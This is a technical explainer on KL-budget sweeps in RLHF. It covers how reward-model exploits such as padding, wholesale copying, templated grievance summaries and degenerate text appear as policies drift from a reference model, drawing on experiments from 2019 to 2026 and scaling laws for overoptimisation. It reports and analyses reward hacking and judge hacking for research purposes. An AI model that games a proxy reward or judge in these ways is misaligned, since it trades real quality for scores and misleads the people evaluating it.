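# Sweeping the KL budget to find when, and in what order, reward model exploits appear

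## What a KL sweep measures, with a small worked example

In a KL sweep, researchers train a language model to raise its score on an imperfect measure of response quality. They let the model move different distances from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and at each distance compare the score with a better estimate of quality. Close to the start, score and quality usually rise together. Farther out, the score keeps rising while quality falls, because the model has learned to produce text that the measure overrates.

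Overoptimisation is researchers' term for the stretch where the score rises while quality falls. An exploit is a recognisable pattern in text that the reward model overrates, such as padding or self-praise. A sweep can record the KL distance at which overoptimisation begins, which exploit appears first, and whether the same exploit appears first in a repeat run. An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

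### From human choices to a score

Sweeps grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for tasks where people can recognise a good response but can't write down a formula for one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues set out the steps in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A policy is any rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses. Their reference policy, the fixed starting model from which they measured distance, was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. It wrote four responses to a prompt, and a human labeller picked the best. They used these choices, 5,000 for the simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number. Training raised the picked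 response's score relative to the other three.

They then trained another copy of the reference policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each run used two million sampled responses. In some runs they also retrained the reward model on new human choices during policy training. In a KL sweep the reward model normally stays frozen, so its initial errors remain for the policy to find.

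The frozen reward model's score is the proxy reward. A sweep also needs a gold reward, which approximates true quality and is not used in training. It can come from human ratings, a larger reward model, or an exact checker if the task has one.

A reward model is least accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If the longer answer is always the better one in the comparison data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and nothing in the data contradicts this for answers far longer than any a labeller read. Training then moves the policy towards those answers because they score well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the same drift towards responses that the evaluator's training data barely covered. It adds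 that using an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses, only shifts the problem, because the reward then reflects the judge's own blind spots. This matters for the newest experiments, many of which use a frozen LLM judge where older ones used a trained reward model.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data, whereas an overoptimised policy can earn a high proxy reward even on new prompts and still give worse answers, because the proxy reward is a flawed measure of answer quality.

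### Distance and its price

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives response y to a prompt, and π(y) for the trained policy's probability. The KL distance is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

a sum over all responses, averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 10 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so implementations sample responses from the trained policy and add up, token by token, the difference between the two log-probabilities, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

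If a policy always gives the same response y, its KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln π₀(y) nats, since the sum then has a single term. That is 6.9 nats if the reference policy writes y once in a thousand tries, and 20.7 nats if it writes y once in a billion.

Ziegler and colleagues charged the policy for this distance. Their training maximises

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the proxy reward, E is the average over the policy's own responses, and λ is the KL coefficient (most papers write β). The penalty keeps the policy near the range where the reward model is valid, and it preserves some variety in the responses. In their style tasks it also did a job that the reward did not do at all: labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

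This objective has an exact best solution, so some features of a sweep can be worked out with pencil and paper:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ ln( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + λ ln Z. Put that into the objective and the terms in π₀ cancel:

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

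The term λ ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which training only approximates. The proxy reward is thus evidence that a response is good, weighted by 1/λ. An exploit is a response for which this evidence is wrong. Its low prior probability keeps it rare while λ is large, but no longer does so at some smaller λ.

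Korbak and colleagues also point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or on several, if they tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. So a loss of variety is not by itself a sign that the policy has found an exploit. They also separate two kinds of failure. The posterior can be the wrong target because the reward is wrong, or training can approximate the posterior badly. A sweep shows the combined result, so if an exploit fails to appear, the reward model may be sound, or the run may have stopped well short of its optimum.

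### Coefficient, distance and steps

Papers on overoptimisation vary the coefficient λ, the KL distance reached or the number of training steps, and these are easy to confuse.

λ is a setting, whereas distance is an outcome. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ and different seeds (the seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness) sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore let λ vary during training. When the policy was farther out than a target distance, λ rose by up to 2 per cent per update, and when the policy was closer in, λ fell by up to as much. They aimed one style task at 6 nats and the other at 10 in this way.

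With no penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run twice as long goes about four times as far. Lambert notes that either quantity can serve as the horizontal axis of the same rise-and-fall curve. But a result in steps can be converted to nats only if someone recorded the distance during that run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against frozen LLM judges with λ set to zero and dated exploits by training step. At λ = 0 the exact optimum is total collapse onto the best-scoring responses, so all that can vary is how far the run has progressed toward that collapse.

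KL distance is also an imperfect gauge. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold score. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

The questions a sweep is meant to answer need to be defined with the same care. "When do the curves part?" could refer to the point where a gap between proxy and gold first opens, or the point where gold stops rising. "Which exploit comes first?" can be answered only after setting a threshold for when an exploit has appeared. *SimHack* (2026), a study that forecasts reward hacking before a run starts, dates the onset to the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. Lyu and colleagues use a much lower threshold, a rise of 5 percentage points over the starting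 rate at two evaluations in a row. Whether repeated runs agree depends on whether the new seed changed the reward model, the order of the data, or only the policy's sampling. *SimHack* treats the onset as a probability distribution because repeated runs of the same recipe can develop differently.

### Four types of response

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates these distinctions. Suppose every response to a prompt is ordinary, good, padded (a decent answer with a lot of filler) or degenerate (such as a lone bracket).

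| Type | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 0.001 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Degenerate | 0.000000001 | 3 | −2 |

The proxy is right that good responses beat ordinary ones. It overrates padding, and it gives its highest score to the worst type.

Grouping responses into types loses nothing here, provided that all responses of one type earn the same proxy reward. This is because the KL distance splits into a part for movement between types and a part for movement within them, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) explains for a similar grouping. Movement within a type doesn't increase the reward, so the exact optimum includes none. A real run may well include some, for instance by drifting towards a particular phrase, and its measured KL distance will then exceed the distance it has moved between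 types.

Putting the four types into the formula for π* gives the following optimum for each value of λ. A smaller λ, and so a larger 1/λ, means a weaker penalty.

| 1/λ | λ | Ordinary | Good | Padded | Degenerate | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | ~0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.46 | 48% | 48% | 4% | ~0 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
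| 3.7 | 0.27 | 14% | 61% | 25% | ~0 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 4.6 | 0.22 | 4% | 48% | 48% | ~0 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | ~0 | 0.4% | 97% | 2% | 2.02 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| 13.8 | 0.072 | ~0 | ~0 | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | −0.85 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | ~0 | ~0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 20.7 |

The most common type changes three times, at 1/λ of about 2.2, 4.6 and 13.8. True quality peaks at 0.69, at a KL divergence of 2.2 nats, and falls back to its starting value by about 7.8 nats. Proxy reward rises throughout the sweep.

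True quality starts to fall before any exploit becomes the most common response type. When quality peaks, good responses are still the most common by a wide margin, and padding makes up a quarter of the output. Someone who looked only at the typical response would notice nothing wrong until 3.6 nats.

The threshold for onset also matters a lot. The share of responses with padding passes 10 per cent at 1.2 nats, while true quality is still rising, and 50 per cent at 3.7 nats, when quality is already falling. Two teams with identical data could therefore disagree about whether padding came before or after the decline, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

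The spacing of the sweep also matters, because equal steps in λ do not give equal steps in distance. Between 1/λ = 7 and 1/λ = 10, the policy moves less than one nat because padding already dominates and no other behavior has begun to replace it. Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 then moves the policy from 7.1 nats to 20.7. A sweep with only those two settings would show almost pure padding, then almost pure degeneracy, and would miss the transition between them.

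A policy that gives only one type of response has a KL divergence of −ln π₀ nats, which is 2.3 for good, 6.9 for padded and 20.7 for degenerate. The padded and degenerate values are close to the optimal policy's KL when those types dominate. The value for good responses is not, because they reach at most about 63 per cent of the optimal policy's responses before padded ones displace them.

### The crossing rule

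The points where the lead changes follow from the formula for π* in two lines. Divide the optimal probability of type j by that of type i, and the constant Z drops out:

π*(j)/π*(i) = ( π₀(j)/π₀(i) ) · exp( (r(j) − r(i))/λ ).

Set the ratio to one and solve. If j is rarer than i under the reference policy and has the higher proxy reward, it overtakes i at

1/λ = ln( π₀(i)/π₀(j) ) / ( r(j) − r(i) ).

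For padding against good responses, this is ln(0.1/0.001)/(2 − 1), or 4.6. In Bayesian terms, the numerator is the log prior odds against padding, in nats, and the denominator is how fast the evidence for padding builds up as λ falls. The rule doesn't depend on true quality, so at the optimum a harmful exploit and a real improvement with the same prior probability and the same score appear at the same λ.

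*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition and tests it on a small simulated problem. Two high-reward responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. Under the condition, the preference between them should switch at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

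With more than two types, plotting ln π₀ + r/λ against 1/λ gives a straight line for each type. The intercept is the log of the type's reference probability, the slope is its proxy reward, and the type with the highest line leads. As 1/λ increases, a line can only be overtaken by a steeper one, so the types take the lead in rising order of proxy reward. Some types never lead. If the reference probability of padding were below one in 100,000, or its proxy reward below 1.5, the optimum would pass straight from good responses to degenerate ones at 1/λ = 9.2. Two reward models trained from different seeds could easily differ by half a point in how they score padding, and this alone could remove an exploit from the sequence or bring it back.

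GX-Chen and colleagues infer that responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference policy, whatever λ is. So if a judge only passes or fails each response, changing λ cannot reorder the responses that pass. The rule also depends on the direction of the divergence, because the optimum takes a different form when the penalty is KL(π₀‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO may in effect have estimated that version by accident. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient algorithm, like PPO, that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt.

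### Where a training run can leave the script

The crossing rule gives the order of exploits at the exact optimum. A training run need not follow it.

One reason is that many runs use a λ so small that their optimum lies far beyond every crossing. GX-Chen and colleagues call λ = 0.001 a commonly used value. At that value, a difference of 0.1 in reward between two otherwise equally likely responses makes the better-scoring one 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum. In the four-type example, 1/λ would be 1,000, while the last crossing is at 13.8. If such a run shows padding before degeneracy, the order comes from the path of training, because the optimum is degenerate text throughout the run.

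The route depends on what the policy samples. The formula for π* uses the score of every possible response, including those that the reference policy writes once in a billion tries, but during training the policy learns only from the responses it has drawn. A main run in Lyu and colleagues' experiments draws 76,800 responses over 300 steps. At the starting probabilities of the example, that many draws would contain about 77 padded responses. It would take about 13,000 such runs to produce one degenerate response, unless learning from other responses raised its probability along the way. Their control run, which used a policy they had not primed with exploits, is consistent with this. It produced only 5 responses matching any of the 14 exploit patterns they tracked, and no exploit took hold, although another group had already seen a policy exploit the same judge. Lyu and colleagues base their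 forecasts on exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a run at λ = 0.05 finds padding but never samples a degenerate response. It settles 6.9 nats from the reference policy, while the optimum is 20.7 nats away. Because its search was worse, the policy has a true quality of 0.3, higher than the optimum's −2. Its penalised reward is lower, at 1.65 against the optimum's 1.96. At a fixed λ, the penalised reward falls in exact proportion to the policy's divergence from π*, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this relation to compare training methods. The penalised reward can rank runs by how close they came to π*, but nobody knows Z for a real language model, so the remaining gap is usually unknown.

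Departures can also have causes other than sampling. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO in practice optimise surrogates that only approximate the penalised objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when λ is small and the network cannot represent π* exactly, training tends towards policies that repeat a handful of accepted responses, even where π* would keep many. A policy that concentrates early on one exploit may also stop sampling the others, and so stay with that one.

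There is also direct evidence that the route affects true quality. Some training schemes periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. In theory, k rounds of this have the same optimum as a single run with the coefficient λ/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two and found that the proxy rewards matched as predicted, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

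## The first sweeps, judged by people (2019 to 2020)

The KL penalty was first used in language-model training to keep text plausible. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward while staying as close as possible to a prior policy. The prior was a sequence model trained on data, and the new model maximised E[r]/c − KL. Multiplying this by c gives the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used, with c in place of λ. The reward came from rules of music theory rather than a learned reward model.

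*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then applied the penalty to chatbots, with a reward computed from people's reactions in recorded conversations. Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences, and human raters scored them significantly higher than the baselines. These chatbots also drifted towards polite, cheerful talk, presumably because such talk had drawn positive reactions in the recordings. The drift is a mild example of what a sweep is meant to find, since it is a style that happens to earn high reward.

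### Reward against distance, without a measure of quality

Ziegler and colleagues came close to a sweep in 2019. Their test task used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a known reward, the log-odds of positive sentiment under a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They plotted reward against KL distance for a range of policies. Because they knew the reward, they could also estimate the exact optimum π* by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/λ). After two million samples PPO was well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. At large KL distances the estimate would have needed too many samples, so the plot shows only PPO's results there.

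The plot has no gold reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that the text became less natural as reward rose, but nobody scored it along the curve. With no KL penalty, the policy answered different prompts with the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated it 99.97 per cent positive. Adding a bonus for varied output gave slightly more varied gibberish with about the same score.

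The KL penalty keeps text fluent, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong outputs. In one run, which trained while the researchers were asleep, a coding error reversed the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

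### Labellers who rewarded copying

In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the human judgements were a weak point. The researchers fixed λ at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles, and kept collecting labels as the policy trained. The resulting policy copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of Reddit comparisons and 84 per cent of news comparisons. They liked the first three sentences of the source, an even cruder summary, slightly better than the policy's summaries.

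One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying policy's summaries accurate, compared with 6 in each dataset for the starting model. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that labellers checked for copying because it is a fast way to check accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four summaries about 60 per cent of the time, and with the labellers less than half the time.

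This matters for any sweep that uses human ratings as its gold reward. If these labellers had judged the policies at increasing distances, the proxy and gold rewards might well have risen together while the summaries turned into extracts. The gold reward must not share the error that the policy exploits, and human ratings don't guarantee that.

The starting model also affected how much the policy copied. When Ziegler and colleagues began from a model already trained on human-written summaries, the final policy copied whole sentences only 6 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 30 per cent on news. Labellers preferred the heavy copier to this policy by 80 to 20 on Reddit posts and 74 to 26 on news. A policy that copied more would therefore probably have scored higher, but training did not produce one. The heavy copier's own starting model wrote the most novel summaries of the models Ziegler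 and colleagues compared, so the copying did not come from there. The two starting models also opened with the source's first three words about equally often, 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 10.4 and 9.4 per cent on news.

### Varying the penalty on purpose

The first sweep with a separate judgement of quality came a year later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the labelling and used larger models. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Choosing at random between two options would give 50 per cent agreement.

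They also stopped retraining the reward model while the policy learned. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained a reward model on them, and then kept it frozen. Christiano and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a reward model trained only in advance can lead to bizarre behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* suggested that the 2017 method failed because it had no KL penalty. If so, weakening the penalty, as the 2020 sweep did, should bring the bizarre behaviour back.

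The task was to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The reference policy was a 1.3-billion-parameter model in the style of GPT-3, trained on summaries that the posters had written. The reward model was the same size. It was an earlier version than the one used for the paper's main results, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, a little under three-quarters of the final set. Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies against it with a range of λ values, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. The gold reward was the share of these comparisons that the policy won.

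Proxy and gold could share a vertical axis because the reward model's training treated the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person would prefer one summary to the other. A summary that scores 1 point higher is therefore predicted to win 73 per cent of the time, and this predicted win rate can be compared with the actual one.

Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the actual win rate fell below the predicted one, and then the summaries got worse. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a companion post to the paper, locates the peak in quality by predicted reward instead of KL distance. The best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written references. This fits the idea that a reward model becomes unreliable outside the range of its training data, though one curve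 is weak evidence.

Stiennon and colleagues list three policies trained against the same reward model. They ended 3.8 nats from the reference policy at λ = 0.10, 9.4 nats at λ = 0.07 and 19.0 nats at λ = 0.05, so halving λ took the policy five times as far. The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries they print reached 250 nats. Spread over about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token is about 150 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. The reward model's training comparisons included summaries from a few optimised policies, but the farthest of those policies was only 3.2 nats from the model it started from.

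The final reward model was trained on additional comparisons, nearly half of them between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against it ended at 18.0 nats, and labellers preferred its summaries to the references 61 per cent of the time. The KL distance at which quality declines therefore depends on the reward model and its data.

### What "anti-correlated" means

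Stiennon and colleagues write that with enough optimisation the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences. This applies to the far end of the curve, where a policy with a higher predicted win rate had a lower actual one. The score was worse than uninformative there, because further gains in score went with further losses in quality.

The reward model's weights stayed fixed throughout the sweep and only the summaries changed, so it would have ranked ordinary summaries as well at the end as at the start. The curve therefore doesn't show that the reward model was bad in general. A reward model can rank ordinary summaries accurately and still be unsafe for a policy to optimise against.

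Comparing policies also differs from comparing two summaries by one policy. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter models, the reward model agreed with labellers on about 70 per cent of pairs written by the supervised model and 62 per cent of pairs written by the policy trained with PPO. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71 to about 60 per cent, so although the reward model's drop looks like the start of the same decline, much of it may be because the pairs were harder to tell apart.

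### The summaries at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from the policy at 250 nats. The subjects range from a broken fridge to old scars, but all eight summaries follow one template. Each begins with someone doing something ("stubbornly" in six of them) despite a reason not to, followed by three question marks. This is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, "thoghtwise". Next comes a complaint about someone's "dumbass" behaviour, policy or attitude, and nearly all the summaries end with a plea for help.

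OpenAI illustrates the change with one post, in which a 28-year-old asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. Two of the summaries give roughly that question. In the overoptimised one, he stubbornly postpones the hobby for logistical reasons, harms his progress "both personally and academically", and wants to change "this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". The post doesn't mention a policy, logistical reasons or studies.

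Still, Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries keep the rough gist of the posts, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' policy without a penalty had lost all connection with the prompt. The difference probably comes from the rewards, because a sentiment classifier gives a high score to cheerful words on any subject, while a summary reward model scores the summary against the post. In a separate test, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a post's own title above a random title 97 per cent of the time. A policy trained against such a model has to mention the fridge, but can fill the rest of the summary with whatever scores well.

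Stiennon and colleagues don't name the exploit, but another of their tests may help explain the closing plea. They took posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original summary only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. About 62 per cent of the posts in the dataset come from two relationship forums, where requests for advice are common, so a small reward model could easily have learned that a good summary ends in one. The test used a later reward model than the sweep did, so the connection is plausible but not proven. The summaries from the sweep are also long, which fits the reward models' known bias towards length. The paper doesn't explain the misspellings.

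### A weaker measure peaks sooner

The same paper contains another sweep, which varies the proxy and uses no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n summaries from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues give its KL distance as ln n − (n − 1)/n, and they went up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats. As proxies they used three reward models and, for comparison, ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Labellers again judged the results.

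Selecting summaries by ROUGE made quality peak at a smaller n, and at a substantially lower win rate, than selecting them by any of the reward models. The comparison is fair because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the summaries, so a proxy's scale has no effect and the same n gives the same KL distance for every proxy. In a PPO sweep, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so proxies with different scales are hard to compare at the same λ.

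ROUGE had looked tolerable before anyone optimised against it. It agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent of pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance.

KL distances in this sweep can't be compared directly with those in the PPO sweep. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally when their average reward was the same, but the PPO policy was farther from the reference policy in KL.

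### The limits of one curve

The PPO sweep showed that true quality rises and then falls, and that it can fall a long way, but it showed little about the order in which exploits appear. Stiennon and colleagues recorded how often each policy won but did not count padding, pleas for help or invented grievances. The printed examples of overoptimised text all come from the policy at 250 nats, so the plea for help may have appeared long before the misspellings, or the whole template may have appeared at once.

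They also report no repeated runs of the sweep. For each reward model they tried 3 to 10 seeds, because the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer affected the results, and they kept the version that did best on validation data. The curve and the template therefore come from a single reward model, and another seed might have produced a different template. Ziegler and colleagues ran five seeds on a task with an automatic reward, but left error bars off their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance.

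These sweeps were hard to run and repeat because every point on the curve needs its own PPO run and a fresh batch of human comparisons each time. Stiennon and colleagues reported that the training data for their reward models took thousands of labeller hours, and that PPO training of their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) have since rebuilt the method with public code and models, and reproduced the finding that larger models gain more from it. Their work makes the training easier to repeat, but a sweep judged by people still needs new human comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this need in 2022 by using a larger reward model in place of the labellers.

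## Scaling laws for the point of decline (2022)

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. This let the researchers measure gold reward throughout a sweep and repeat the sweep for many reward models.

### The synthetic setup

The policies were GPT-3 models first fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response was always labelled the better one. Sampling the labels according to the gold model's confidence gave noisier results. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two smaller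 proxies that barely beat chance.

Most experiments optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, by best-of-n or by PPO. λ was zero in every PPO run outside one experiment on the penalty itself. The points on an RL curve are checkpoints from a single run as it moves farther and farther from the initial policy, whereas the 2020 points came from separate runs. A best-of-n sweep takes even less compute, because one large pool of responses gives an estimate for every smaller n.

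To make reward models comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

Other researchers have since reused the design with different models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, studies repeated rounds of reward model training with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy.

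### Two laws

The laws use d, the square root of the KL distance, because reward at first rises linearly with it. If a new policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(εr) and rescales, with ε small, the average of r rises by about ε·Var(r) and the KL distance is about ε²·Var(r)/2. The gain in reward is therefore roughly proportional to √KL. In PPO without a penalty, d also grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

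Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for RL.

The values of α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial rate of improvement. In the RL law, α is the gold reward at 1 nat, where ln d is zero. In both, β sets how quickly further movement stops increasing the gold reward. Both laws were chosen from various formulas because they fit the curves, and neither was derived from a theory.

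Dividing by d makes the laws easier to use. For best-of-n, R/d plotted against d should be a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. For RL, the same is true when R/d is plotted against ln d. If the law holds, a line fitted to the early part of a sweep is therefore enough to locate the peak.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/(2β), which is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β ln d equals β, so the gold reward is βd*.

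The lower rows of this table use invented values of α and β.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d* at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | βd* |
| Distance where gold reward is back at zero | 2d* | 2.72d* |
| Invented values | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.3 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 106 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| KL where gold reward is back at zero (nats) | 25 | 786 |

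In the best-of-n example, quality peaks at an n of about 1,400. It would fall back to its starting level only at about 200 billion samples per prompt, so nobody would ever observe the full decline. A PPO run, however, can continue until all the gains in quality are lost.

Both peaks are flat. Whatever α and β are, a best-of-n policy at half the peak's KL already has 91 per cent of the peak gold reward, and an RL policy has 95 per cent. At twice the peak's KL, the figures are 83 and 92 per cent. Someone who picks the highest point of a noisy RL curve could easily be wrong about the peak's KL by a factor of two, though the policy's gold reward would be only slightly below the maximum. Fitting the whole curve helps, but the estimate is very sensitive to the fit because the RL peak's KL depends exponentially on α/β. In the example, a β that is 5 per cent too low moves the predicted peak from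 106 nats to 151.

The RL law also fails near zero, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which fixes the slope but extrapolated much worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), needed a third parameter, and the best fits had a small γ, which makes it nearly the same as the logarithmic law. The failure near zero matters for dating exploits because they can appear early. In the four-type example, the share of responses with padding passed 10 per cent at 1.2 nats, far below the range where the RL law fits well.

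### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. This was a test the law could have failed, but the extrapolation is fairly short, since a 60-fold increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The test for RL was weaker because the researchers chose the formula after seeing the full curves. They then fitted it to the low-KL part of each curve and compared its predictions with the rest.

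Proxy scores were harder to predict than gold scores. They seem to grow roughly in proportion to d at large distances, but a straight line fitted them badly, and extrapolations of the two laws were too low. So the laws can forecast where gold reward stops rising, but not reliably how far apart the proxy and gold scores will be by then.

### Larger reward models

With the policy and the 90,000 comparisons held constant, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For RL, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β changed, falling as reward models grew. Gold reward at 1 nat was therefore about the same for small and large proxies, but it peaked later and higher with a larger proxy. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to 403 and raises the gold reward there from 3.1 to 5.0.

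More recent experiments with LLM judges also find that size helps, though they measure it differently. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled the data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies were trained by online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and DPO makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. Quality was an Elo rating computed from the gold judge's choices, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. In a fit to 16 runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with about 136 more Elo points for judges that answer at once, and 116 for judges that write out their reasoning first. Each configuration had only one run, and among the reasoning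 judges, the 8-billion-parameter model gave a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems against frozen judges, with an exact checker as the gold standard. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy, averaged over seeds, never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. Within a model family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69). This agrees in direction with the 2022 size result, although true quality hardly rose here, which leaves little for a scaling law to describe.

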